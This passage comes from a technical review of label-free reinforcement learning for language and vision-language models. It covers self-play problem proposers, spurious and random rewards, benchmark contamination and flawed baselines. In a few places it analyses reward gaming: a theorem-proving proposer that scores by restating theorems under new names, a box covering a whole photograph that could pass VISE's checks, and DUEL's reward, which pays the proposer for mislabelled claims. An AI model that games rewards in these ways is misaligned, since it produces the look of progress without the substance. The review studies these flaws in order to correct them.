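A strict filter doesn't guarantee continued progress, either. In one run with the filter on and correct-output rewards, accuracy rose quickly for 160 updates, then more slowly as the solver reused old problems, and stopped improving after about 440. Late in training with a strict filter, fewer than 1% of new proposals entered the training set. Pu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the system's limits on difficulty, since most proposals no longer suited the solver. Relaxing the filter after 150 clean updates left accuracy at 48% by update 500, compared with 69% when the filter stayed strict.

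The proposer can also lose its training signal as the solver improves. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports that one training objective made the solver's answers almost deterministic, so the solver's success rates on individual problems clustered at 0 and 1 and nearly every problem looked either trivial or impossible. Training with generated problems ended no better than training without them. Majority-vote rewards are especially prone to this problem because they push the solver towards giving the same answer every time.

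Another cause is that the problems become too similar. Removing R-Zero's repetition penalty lowered the 4B model's mathematics average from 48.1% to 45.8%. But the penalty compares only questions in the same batch, so the proposer can still write nearly the same batch repeatedly. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* caps how many problems in its whole store can have the same type, number of variables, number of constraints and direction (maximize or minimize). This keeps near-copies from filling the store, but a proposer could stay under the cap by changing the number of variables without requiring any new reasoning.

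### Adding some human examples

R-Few is meant to keep the generated problems from narrowing and their labels from drifting. It shows the proposer up to five human examples before it writes a question. The solver trains on medium-difficulty questions, both generated and human, and the human ones count double.

With 5% of the web questions, this raised Qwen3-8B-Base to 56.7%, three points above R-Zero. Yu and colleagues emphasize that this also beats General-Reasoner, which used all of the questions. But that lead comes from AMC, a small contest benchmark, and the two models have practically the same average on the other eight benchmarks.

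The amount of human data is also larger than the percentages suggest. Five percent of 232,000 is 11,600 examples, more than the 7,500 training problems in MATH, and even 1% is 2,320. Since the solver trains directly on these examples, the labels alone could account for some of the gain over R-Zero. The main comparison doesn't include a model trained on the same 11,600 examples without self-play, so it can't separate the effect of the labelled data from that of self-play.

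### Rewarding problems for what they teach

Two equally difficult problems can differ in how useful they are for training. A solver might succeed half the time both on a puzzle about an obscure text format and on one that requires careful algebra, and a reward based on difficulty would be the same for both. The most direct solution is to train a copy of the solver on a group of problems and measure how much it improves. A method called SOAR does this, but it takes a lot of compute.

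*CompassPlay* estimates the benefit without the extra training. A gradient is the direction in which a training example would change the model's parameters. If $g$ is the gradient from a proposed problem with a verified solution, and $g_{\text{ref}}$ the gradient from a set of reference problems, the proposer's reward is

$$r=\cos(g,g_{\text{ref}})=\frac{g\cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert}.$$

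If the solver had only two parameters, a problem with gradient (3, 4) would earn a reward of 0.6 when the reference gradient is (1, 0). A problem with gradient (6, 8) would earn the same, so the proposer gets no extra reward for problems that only make the updates larger. As before, problems that the solver always or never solves don't earn this reward.

In the code experiment, the reference set was 32 MATH problems with worked solutions, so the method uses a few labels. Over three runs, CompassPlay averaged 58.4% on code and 50.4% on mathematics, compared with 56.9% and 47.7% for Absolute Zero's reward. The mathematics score varied by about three points between runs. Computing the gradients takes time, and after 69 hours of GPU time, the lead was only 1.0 point on code and 0.7 on mathematics.

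For theorem proving in Lean, the reference was the solver's own proof of a theorem shown to the proposer. The proposer took a shortcut by repeating the theorem with different names, and by the 75th round, 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies. Multiplying the reward by the share of the wording that was new reduced this to less than 0.5%. After 150 rounds, the solver had proved 2,031 of 3,323 target theorems, compared with 2,010 when the proposer's reward depended only on difficulty. It had already reached 2,010 after 93 rounds, with 40% less computation, but each method had only one run.

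## Do label-free rewards work on problems with images?

Most of the rewards described so far were designed for text, but many also work with vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In these models, a vision encoder turns the image into tokens, and a language model processes these tokens together with the question to write an answer.

An image gives the model two more ways to go wrong. The model can misperceive the image, for example by seeing two mugs where there is one, and then reason correctly from the wrong count. It can also mostly ignore the image and give the answer that usually goes with the question's wording.

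In *Paying More Attention to Visual Tokens in Self-Evolving Large Multimodal Models*, Venkatraman, Thawkar and colleagues (2026) call the second problem visual under-conditioning. One of their examples is a photograph of a skateboard on a metal ledge. When asked what the skateboard is resting on, models trained with earlier label-free methods tend to name something more common, such as a ramp.

If all eight rollouts answer "ramp", a majority vote gives each the full reward of 1, even though a model could have given that answer without seeing the photograph. Because the rewards are all equal, GRPO does not correct the mistake, and more samples would share the same bias.

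Venkatraman, Thawakar and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence that models overlook image details they are able to read. In *Perception Before Supervision*, they searched for regions of an image where blurring barely changed the model's answer probabilities, but enlarging the region changed them and made the model more certain. They then trained the model to predict from the full image what it predicted from the enlarged region. This method, which is distillation rather than reinforcement learning, raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, by 3.6 points. Because they selected regions that fit this description, their experiment shows that models overlook readable details, but not how often.

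### Majority voting on visual mathematics

Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Post-Training for Multi-Modal LLM Reasoning via GRPO*, applied the majority-vote reward to image problems without changing it. Their method is called MM-UPT. They hid the answers in three sets of visual mathematics problems and trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on each set separately. These are its average scores on four visual mathematics benchmarks, compared with GRPO on the same problems with labels:

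| Training problems | Majority vote | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Geometry3K | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| GeoQA | 52.0% | 51.7% |
| MMR1 | 53.2% | 53.2% |

Majority voting matched or slightly beat labels on two of the three sets, but labels did better every time on the MathVerse benchmark. Training with labels raised the MathVerse score from 43.8% to between 45.0% and 46.4%, while majority voting left it between 42.5% and 44.9%. MathVerse was built to test whether models read the diagrams, so this fits the worry that voting rewards agreement between answers more than use of the image. It is only one benchmark, though, and the gap on MMR1 was tiny.

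As with text, voting fails when the model is usually wrong. Training on ThinkLite-11K, a set of problems that the model rarely solves, lowered all four benchmark scores and brought the average down to 44.1%. Wei and colleagues recommend using MM-UPT after labelled training, not in place of it.

They also had the model write its own questions from the images alone. Training on these gave averages of 52.2% to 52.7%, about as good as training on the original questions. Longer self-play is harder to control. Xu, Miao and colleagues (2026) found in *RISE* that without controls, the proposer's questions became less tied to the image and drifted towards a few easy types, such as counting.

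Their method gives the proposer a bonus for neglected types of question and has the solver judge whether each question can be answered from the image and whether the majority answer is correct. Over seven benchmarks, this raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 48.2% to 52.3% and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 53.4% to 57.4%. However, the checks aren't independent, so a solver that assumes skateboards rest on ramps may also approve "ramp" as the answer.

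### A game with a blank image

*Vision-Zero* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gets a correct answer from the rules of a game. It adapts the party game "Who Is the Spy?", with one model playing all five players. Four civilians receive an image and the spy receives a blank one. The players take turns giving clues about the image, and each can read the earlier clues. After two rounds, the civilians vote on who the spy is.

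A civilian gets a reward of 1 for naming the spy, −0.5 for answering that it can't tell, and −1 for naming someone else. The game assigns the roles, so this reward is always accurate. The clues have a separate reward based on the votes. If the spy gets $v_s$ votes, civilian $j$ gets $v_j$, and the civilians average $\bar v$, the rewards are

$$r_s=-0.1\,(v_s-\bar v),\qquad r_j=\frac{0.1}{4}(v_s-\bar v)-0.1\,(v_j-\bar v).$$

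If the spy gets three votes and one civilian gets the fourth, the spy's reward is −0.275. The three civilians without votes get about +0.094 each, and the civilian with one vote gets about −0.006. A civilian therefore does best with a clue that proves it can see the image but tells the spy little. Training switches from votes to clues when the spy becomes easy to find, and back to votes when the spy becomes hard to find.

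Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on computer-generated scenes of simple objects, on charts, or on real photographs. Its average on six mathematics and reasoning benchmarks rose from 41.1% to between 44.3% and 44.5%. (The paper prints 43.3% for the chart version, but its individual scores average 44.3%.) They also trained two InternVL3 models on the simple scenes and compared them with GRPO on labelled mathematics problems:

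| Model | Before | Labels | Vision-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 34.7% | 35.2% | 36.5% |
| InternVL3-14B | 45.8% | 45.4% | 47.4% |

Training on the game gave better results than training on labels in both cases, but the labels hardly helped, so they may have been a weak baseline. It is also unclear how much the game depends on seeing the image. A spy with a blank image will often give vague clues, and a civilian could learn to spot vagueness without checking any clue against the image.

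### Self-correction that starts from labels

*Sherlock* (2025) trains a vision-language model to revise its own reasoning. Existing reasoning models corrected themselves in fewer than 10% of responses, and only half of those corrections led to the right answer. Asking them to try again, or giving them a critique, didn't help and sometimes lowered accuracy.

The training starts with 20,000 annotated examples. It uses preference pairs and an objective that covers the whole line of reasoning, with a KL penalty that varies in strength. Once the model has learned to correct itself, it builds further preference pairs from its own outputs without outside supervision. The final model averaged 64.1% on eight benchmarks with its first answers and 65.4% after correcting them. Only the later stage is label-free, and it depends on the self-correction that the model learned from labelled data.

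### Moving the image and hiding the evidence

Three methods from 2026 are meant to make the reward depend on what is in the image. The first is VISE, from Venkatraman and colleagues. The model names a prominent object in an unlabelled photograph and predicts a box around it. VISE then tests the box in two ways.

In the first test, a program flips, crops or slightly rotates the photograph and calculates where the box should now be. The model predicts a new box for the same object, and the reward measures how well the two match:

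$$R_{\text{geo}}=\frac{\mathrm{GIoU}(B_{\text{calculated}},B_{\text{predicted}})+1}{2}.$$

GIoU is the overlap of two boxes as a share of the total area they cover, minus the share of the smallest box enclosing both that neither covers. Suppose the photograph is 1,000 units wide and the skateboard's box runs from 100 to 300. After a horizontal flip, the box should run from 700 to 900, and a prediction that matches exactly earns a reward of 1. If the model predicts 100 to 300 again, the overlap is zero and half of the enclosing box is empty, so GIoU is −0.5 and the reward is 0.25.

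The second test blurs the area inside the original box. The reward is 1 if the model reports that the object was visible before the blurring and is not visible afterwards, and 0 otherwise. The total reward is the average of the rewards from the two tests.

Neither test checks whether the model has named the object correctly. A box around the whole photograph could also pass both, because a flip leaves the box in the same place and blurring the whole image hides the object. VISE's KL penalty may have kept this from harming the results.

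VISE's largest gains are on captions. On COCO, a set of everyday photographs, Qwen3-VL-2B's CIDEr score, which measures how closely a caption matches the wording of human ones, rose from 21.5 to 38.4. With random rewards it was 21.4, so the improvement comes from VISE's reward. The share of mentioned objects that weren't in the image fell from 13.2% to 8.2%. However, METEOR, another measure of similarity to human captions, rose only from 26.3 to 27.4, so part of the CIDEr gain may come from a change in style.

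### One true claim and one false one

In *DUEL* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a proposer writes a true claim about an image and then changes it slightly to make it false. For an image of a skateboard, the two claims might be "The skateboard is resting on a metal ledge" and "The skateboard is resting on a wooden ledge". A solver has to answer yes to the first and no to the second. Both claims sound plausible, so the wording alone gives little help.

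The solver's reward for a response is

$$R_S=\sigma\cdot(-\ell),$$

where $\sigma$ is +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, and $\ell$ is the average log probability of the response's tokens. Qiu and colleagues describe this as rewarding confident correct answers, but the printed formula does the opposite. A correct response with $\ell=-0.2$ earns 0.2, and a less confident one with $\ell=-1$ earns 1. The sign may be a misprint.

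The proposer receives the negative of the solver's reward, plus a bonus of $0.2\,e^{-5d}$, where $d$ is the share of the claim's words that changed. In the example, one word in eight changed, so the bonus is about 0.11.

The weakness is that the verdicts treated as correct depend on the proposer reading the image properly. If a claim it labels "true" is false, a solver that correctly answers no loses reward. The proposer gains when this happens, so the formula rewards mislabelling, and nothing in it discourages that.

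DUEL raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average on eight benchmarks from 64.6% to 66.0%. In the same comparison, MM-UPT reached 65.1%, Vision-Zero 65.5%, and two models trained with human annotations 65.1% and 65.3%. Pairing each false claim with a true one seems to account for all of DUEL's gain, because the average stayed at 64.6% when the proposer wrote the false claim without seeing the true one.

### Letting a program compute the answer

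Heakl, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models*, limit the model's part in producing the answer to reading the image. Their system, VQS, works in four steps:

1. The model turns an image into a structured record. For a photograph, this lists objects, their attributes and how they relate; for a chart, it is a table of values.
2. A fixed program uses the record to write a question and compute the answer. It might select all the mugs in the record and count them.
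3. The model checks each fact behind the answer separately, and the system drops the question if any check fails.
4. The model tries to answer the question four times without the image. If more than half of the attempts are correct, the system drops the question, since it can be answered by guessing.

The system also drops questions that the solver always or never gets right. GRPO then trains the solver with a reward of 0.9 for matching the computed answer and 0.1 for using the right format.

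In one of the paper's examples, a picture contains one mug but three of five responses count two, so a majority vote rewards the wrong answer, while the program returns the correct count of 1. When people checked answers to 500 questions, 94.4% of the answers VQS kept were correct, compared with 76.4% for majority voting and 82.2% when a model judged the answers. VQS kept fewer of the questions, 76% compared with 92% for voting.

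Across ten benchmarks, VQS raised Qwen3-VL-2B from 59.2% to 62.4%, the 4B model from 66.7% to 69.0%, and the 8B model from 68.8% to 71.2%. These gains depend on accurate records. To make the records more accurate, the system samples four per image, has the model check every fact in each one, and trains on the best. Without this training, 13.2% of the computed answers were wrong and the 2B solver ended at 58.0%, below its starting score of 59.2%. Removing the no-image test lowered the 2B solver's final score only from 62.4% to 61.8%.

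VQS needs no labelled answers, but people wrote its 70 families of question templates. The same model reads facts from the image and checks them, so it can confirm its own mistakes. Heakl and colleagues had four other models review the facts it had accepted. At least two of them rejected 26.7% of the arrows in diagrams and 8.3% of the chart values, but none of the claims that an object was present.

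### Which tasks improve?

Scores on visual mathematics improved under most of these methods, though by very different amounts. RISE raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 23.2% to 28.3% on MathVision, while DUEL raised it by 1.4 points on both MathVerse and MathVista. Wei and colleagues report that MM-UPT raised MathVista scores from 66.3% to 72.9%, but when Qiu and colleagues tested it, scores rose only from 68.4% to 69.4% on MathVista and did not change on MathVerse.

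Scores on chart benchmarks improved more when the training images were also charts. Vision-Zero raised the average on four chart benchmarks from 61.0% to 64.6% after training on charts, but only to 62.4% after training on simple scenes. Training on simple scenes also left the score on MuirBench, which tests understanding of several images at once, unchanged at 58.2%.

The next table shows score changes, in points, for one model, Qwen3-VL-4B. EvoLMM is an earlier self-play method that rewards the solver when an answer agrees with its other answers. The Vision-Zero row shows results from training on simple scenes. OK-VQA questions need outside knowledge as well as the image.

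| Method | ScienceQA | ChartQA | OK-VQA | LogicVista | COCO captions (CIDEr) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoLMM | +1.0 | +0.3 | −1.1 | −0.2 | +3.2 |
| Vision-Zero | +1.0 | +0.5 | +0.6 | −0.7 | −2.7 |
| VISE | +2.5 | +1.8 | +1.0 | −2.1 | +12.3 |
| VQS | +5.6 | – | +0.3 | +0.3 | – |

VISE improved captions the most but made visual logic worse, and the same happened on the 8B model. Rewarding a model for finding objects doesn't seem to teach it to reason about them. VQS showed the opposite pattern, with its largest gains coming from templates that combine several facts, such as subtracting one chart value from another (7.4 points). Templates about a single attribute added only 0.4 points, and those about whether an object is present lost 0.2, probably because the model could already answer such questions.

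Venkatraman and colleagues argue that agreement rewards make captions worse because the model never has to describe what it sees. EvoLMM did make captions worse on the 2B model, lowering the COCO score from 21.5 to 20.8. It also lowered the OK-VQA score from 40.8% to 38.0%, but raised the ScienceQA score by 3.6 points. On the 4B model, EvoLMM improved captions on COCO but lowered the score on Flickr30k, another set of photographs, from 31.1 to 28.2. On the 8B model, its caption scores changed by less than one point.

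## How much of the gain comes from the reward itself?

A model can improve under a label-free reward for reasons unrelated to the reward. It may learn to put its answer in the format the grader expects, or the update rule may strengthen behaviours it already had. An unsuitable prompt may also have made its starting score artificially low. One way to separate these causes from the effect of the reward is to train with a reward that contains no information about correctness and measure how much of the gain remains.

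Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% on MATH-500. They ran GRPO for 300 updates with each of five rewards:

| Reward | A response earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the untrained model's most common answer in 64 tries | 27.1 |
| Wrong answers | it matches a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
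| Random | a simulated coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it contains a non-empty answer box | 13.8 |

The random reward produced almost three quarters of the gain that labels did. Labels gained 7.7 points more than the random reward, and the majority vote gained 5.7 points more. With 500 problems, chance can easily shift each score by about two points.

Shao and colleagues got gains similar to those from a fair coin when each response had a 70%, 30% or even 0.1% chance of a reward. With 16 rollouts per problem, a 0.1% chance means that only about one problem in 63 has any rewarded rollout, and the other problems provide no learning signal. A probability of zero changed nothing, as expected.

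Rewards other than correct labels helped much less on newer problems. On AIME 2024, the random and wrong-answer rewards each added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct labels. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the models' training data, correct labels had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B improved with every reward except the random one, which gave less consistent results. Other model families mostly did not benefit. OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with labels. Llama models gained little from the spurious rewards, and some got worse. Shao and colleagues also ran TTRL on ten models and often found no gain outside the Qwen family, although its inventors had reported gains on Llama.

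### Reasoning in code

Shao and colleagues looked for a habit that training could strengthen in Qwen2.5-Math but not in the other models. They found one in what they call code reasoning. The model often writes a Python program in the middle of its solution and then writes what it expects the program to output, although nothing runs the code. Before training, 65% of its MATH-500 responses contained Python. Those responses were right 60.9% of the time, and the rest only 28.0%. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for the rest, but only 28.0% fits the overall score.)

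Training with any of the weak or spurious rewards raised the share of responses containing code to about 90% or more. On average, 58% of the model's improvement came from problems where it switched from words to code. When trained with labels, the model used more code at first, then less as it got better at reasoning in words, so it seems to have learned something from the labels that it did not learn from the other rewards.

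Shao and colleagues also prompted the models to reason in code. Making the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 41.6% to 22.2%. This fits their explanation, because neither of those models reasons well in code.

Code reasoning explains only part of the gain. When the researchers also required responses to contain no Python, the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the wrong-answer reward still produced its full gain on MATH-500. A reward for avoiding repetition, which gave zero to any response that repeated a string more than ten times, also improved the model. Code reasoning is the most visible of several behaviours that accompany correct answers and seem easy to strengthen in this model.

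### How a random reward can push in one direction

A random reward shouldn't favour code over words. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, so when rewards are random, a response's expected advantage is zero and the updates to each token's probability should cancel out over time. Because a random reward ignores correctness, if most responses are correct, most of the penalized ones are correct too.

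Shao and colleagues trace the imbalance to GRPO's clipping. With random rewards, the expected push on a token depends on $\rho$, the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and on the clipping limit $\epsilon$. It is proportional to

$$g(\rho)=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } \rho<1-\epsilon,\\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\epsilon\le\rho\le 1+\epsilon,\\ -1 & \text{if } \rho>1+\epsilon.\end{cases}$$

When a token's probability rises above the upper limit, clipping removes the upward pushes from rewarded responses but keeps the downward pushes from unrewarded ones. When it falls below the lower limit, clipping removes the downward pushes and keeps the upward ones. Clipping therefore pulls the token back towards its earlier probability.

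This pull affects likely and unlikely tokens differently. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a token that starts with probability 0.85 is never pulled down, because its upper limit is 1.02 and no probability can exceed 1, but it is pulled up if its probability falls below 0.68. A token that starts at 0.02 is pulled down once its probability exceeds 0.024. Shao and colleagues argue that, over many updates, this concentrates probability on what the model already tends to write. The effect helps Qwen2.5-Math because its habits include writing code, but it is useless or harmful in a model whose habits are less accurate.

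They tested this by removing the effect of clipping in three ways, and none reliably improved accuracy over 650 updates. But this evidence has problems. When clipping was deleted from the loss, results varied widely between random seeds, and some runs still reached high accuracy. The other two versions changed the batch sizes so that clipping never applied, which also cut the number of updates to an eighth.

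A much simpler experiment supports the idea that GRPO has a bias of its own. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues gave it a choice between two actions with equal expected rewards. It drifted towards whichever action was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, did not. In their experiments with language models, however, random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

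Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute that clipping causes the gains. They derive a limit on the size of its effect and conclude that it is not a meaningful learning signal. In their analysis, clipping lowers the policy's entropy, making its outputs more predictable, but lower entropy doesn't by itself improve accuracy. They also report gains from random rewards on Llama and on QwQ, a Qwen reasoning model, so these gains aren't limited to Qwen2.5-Math.

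According to both accounts, clipping concentrates the policy, but not every model should be expected to benefit from this. The accounts differ on whether the concentration explains the gains. Some of Shao and colleagues' runs scored high without clipping, which suggests that clipping isn't always necessary.

Random rewards don't always produce gains, even on Qwen models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty rewards. Two of them, one on code and one on mathematics, found no learning once errors had removed all the information from the reward. The mathematics study used Qwen2.5-7B and flipped the rewards for half the questions. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues make clipping their main explanation for the gains from random rewards, and warn that large gains may "not reflect genuine capability improvements".

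### Benchmark problems in the training data

Another explanation is that Qwen had already been trained on the benchmark problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first part of each problem and asked them to continue. One prompt stopped after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the question, which is about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, word for word and then gave the right answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B produced a different question.

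The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of the problem exactly after seeing the first 60%:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems correctly from these fragments, compared with 2.4% for Llama. This is hard to explain unless the problems were in Qwen's training data, probably with their solutions. Most label-free papers rely on the same benchmarks that Qwen could complete.

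To test the rewards on problems that no model could have memorized, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates random arithmetic expressions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions of five or ten steps and held back 300 for testing. The answers are often long decimals, so an exact match is rare, and they gave partial credit instead. If the model answers $a$ and the correct value is $b$, the reward is

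$$r=1-\tfrac12\min(|a-b|,\,1)-\tfrac12\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\varepsilon},\,1\right),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For a correct value of 50, an answer of 50.2 loses 0.1 for the absolute error and 0.002 for the relative error, so it earns 0.898.

Only the correct reward produced steady improvement. With random rewards or wrong answers as targets, the model stayed near its starting level or made small, unstable gains, which mostly disappeared on the ten-step problems. When the researchers inverted the reward, so that better answers earned less, performance collapsed.

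Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination explains the gains from spurious rewards on MATH-500. Their completion test is convincing evidence of contamination, but their arithmetic test doesn't prove that contamination caused the gains. Random rewards could also fail on arithmetic because the model has no strong tendency there that is worth reinforcing. They note that the model gives its tokens lower probability on these problems, so clipping has less to amplify.

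There is also evidence that Qwen does more than recall answers. Shao and colleagues found that its accuracy held up when the numbers in familiar problems changed, although it stopped using code when the problems had a new story. The format and length rewards that Xin and colleagues tested also helped on AIME 2025 and Minerva Math, where Qwen could complete almost none of the questions. Knowing a type of problem and how to solve it would explain these results better than having memorized the answers.

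*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorization inside the model and links it to particular layers. It counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. But a model can also start getting a question right because it stops repeating itself or learns to box its answer, so this definition partly assumes what the study tries to show.

### When the starting score is too low

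Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised a simpler objection in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*. They examined seven popular papers, including *Spurious Rewards* and three on confidence rewards. They found that in most of these papers the untrained model scored well below its results in Qwen's own reports or in standardized tests. They suspect the low scores came from unsuitable prompts, sampling temperatures and token limits, and from programs that failed to find correct answers. In several cases, the trained model's reported score was lower than the untrained model's score under a better evaluation.

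The measured gain from a random reward depends heavily on the starting score. Shao and colleagues report a rise from 49.4% to 70.8%, a gain of 21.4 points. Chandak and colleagues take their starting score from Hochlehnert and colleagues' standardized tests. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a short review of Shao and colleagues' paper, gives this corrected score as 64.3%. With this starting score, the random reward's gain falls to 6.5 points, the gain from labels falls from 29.1 to 14.2, and the format reward's 13.8-point gain becomes a loss of 1.1.

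This correction leaves the gap between labels and random rewards at 7.7 points, but the random reward achieves 46% of the labelled gain instead of 74%. A claim that a method "nearly matches" labels can therefore depend heavily on the starting score.

The corrected figures aren't a fair comparison either, because they combine a better evaluation of the untrained model with the original evaluation of the trained one. A better prompt might raise both scores. The proper test is to use the same prompts before and after training, and Shao and colleagues did so in an appendix. These are the untrained model's scores on MATH-500:

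| Prompt | Accuracy | Answers the grader could read |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues' prompt | 61.6% | 93.1% |
| Prompt from SimpleRL-Zoo, an earlier RLVR study | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| Meaningless Latin placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

The follow-up post *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the same team, argues that the findings hold across several prompts. Placeholder text alone improved the model by 19.4 points, almost as much as 300 updates with random rewards. Readable answers can't explain the whole improvement, because the placeholder text gave the best accuracy but not the most readable answers.

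The reply supports the critics as much as it answers them. The paper reports that training with the default prompt, the "Math Problem:" prompt and the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt led to similar final scores. Since the starting scores differed by up to 13.8 points, the gains must have differed by about as much. Training did raise scores above what these ordinary prompts achieved alone, but the headline figure comes from the prompt that gave the untrained model its lowest score.

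Labelled training has the same problem. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published models under uniform conditions, they found that reinforcement learning brought little or no statistically significant gain to models that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. It did improve base models such as Qwen2.5-Math, though they often remained behind the versions that Alibaba had instruction-tuned. Hardware also affected the results, with one 1.5B model's AIME 2024 score varying by up to eight points between computing clusters.

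### Does reinforcement learning add new ability?

If random rewards and placeholder text can produce most of a gain, the model probably had the ability before training. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made a similar but broader argument about labelled training in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after RLVR while increasing the number of attempts per problem, k. The trained models did better with one attempt (pass@1), but with enough attempts the base models caught up and often solved more problems.

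Training can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose an untrained model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and training changes these figures to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts, however, the untrained model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model can solve only A.

Several results fit this view. Format, length and label rewards all left pass@64 on MATH-500 almost unchanged in Xin and colleagues' experiments. Shao and colleagues interpret their own results the same way, but only for the amount of computation typical of open-source training.

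The arithmetic experiment is evidence on the other side. With the correct reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's typical answer became better than the best of 16 answers from the untrained model. The answers are long decimals, so lucky guesses can't explain the improvement. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model learned to combine single steps it could already do into longer calculations. But 16 attempts is far fewer than the hundreds that Yue and colleagues used, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct never beat the best of 16 untrained answers, even with the correct reward. Longer training may also matter, since Du and colleagues found a modest gain in reasoning after 2,000 extra updates.

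Pass@k is a poor measure of ability when k is very large, because a model can get answers right by guessing. AIME has a thousand possible answers, so a program guessing at random would get a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts about 23% of the time. A model that guesses sensibly would do better, even without a valid solution to any problem. With enough attempts, any model that gives every possible text some probability will produce a correct answer. The finding that untrained models catch up is therefore best supported where someone has checked the reasoning or where the answers are hard to guess.

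Even if Yue and colleagues are right, a model that solves a problem in 90% of attempts is far more useful than one that solves it in 2%, particularly when nobody can tell which attempt is correct. But their finding means that higher pass@1 after training with a label-free reward doesn't by itself show that a model has learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

### Controls for a label-free result

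A convincing result needs the same prompt, token limit and answer-checking program before and after training, and a starting score from the best ordinary prompt. It also needs these five controls:

- A random reward, with the same algorithm and number of updates, measures what the update rule does without any information. Because these runs can be erratic, it needs several random seeds. Venkatraman and colleagues ran this control for VISE.
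- A format reward measures how much comes from finishing the response and presenting the answer properly. Prabhudesai and colleagues included one in their tests of RENT.
- A labelled run on the same problems shows how much a correct reward can achieve. Researchers should tune it as carefully as their own method and compare improvements, not final scores.
- Several model families are needed because a reward can succeed on Qwen by strengthening habits that other models lack. OLMo is especially useful, because its training data is public and researchers can search it for test problems.
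- Fresh problems, either newer than the model or generated by a program, rule out memorized answers. They should also be separate from the training questions.

Shao and colleagues' runs each took about a day on eight GPUs. At that rate, training a 7B model once with random rewards and once with format rewards would take about two more days.

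## Why can wrong pseudo-labels still improve a model?

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026, *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with a majority-vote reward. The vote was right on only about a third of the training problems, but the model's pass@1 on MATH-500 still rose by 23.7 points. Some of this gain may be unrelated to the votes, since even random rewards can raise a Qwen model's score. It also helps that when the majority is wrong, wrong answers that differ from the majority answer still correctly earn 0.

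There are two main accounts of what else could let wrong pseudo-labels improve a model. One follows a single problem through many updates, and the other adds up the effects of many problems in one update.

### One problem: the majority answer takes over

He and colleagues start from the same best policy under a KL penalty as DPO, which multiplies each response's old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales. With a majority-vote reward, responses with the majority answer gain a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ and the others gain nothing. If the majority answer has a share $p$ of the probability, its new share is

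$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+(1-p)}.$$

This is the same as multiplying the odds, $p/(1-p)$, by $e^{1/\beta}$ each time. With $\beta=1$ and an initial majority share of 0.60, the odds rise from 1.5 to 4.1, 11.1 and then 30.1, and the share rises to 0.80, 0.92 and then 0.97. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so accuracy on the problem rises from 60% to 97% if the majority is right and falls to at most 3% if it is wrong.

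These steps are larger than real ones because each is calculated as if training reached the best policy for the current reward, while an actual update moves only part of the way. The calculation also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy. If the penalty were always measured from the original model, the best policy would keep the share at 0.80 however long training went on.

He and colleagues prove that, if the process repeats, the majority answer's share converges to 1. The proof needs two assumptions:

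- The majority answer never changes.
- Every update covers at least some minimum fraction of the distance to the best policy.

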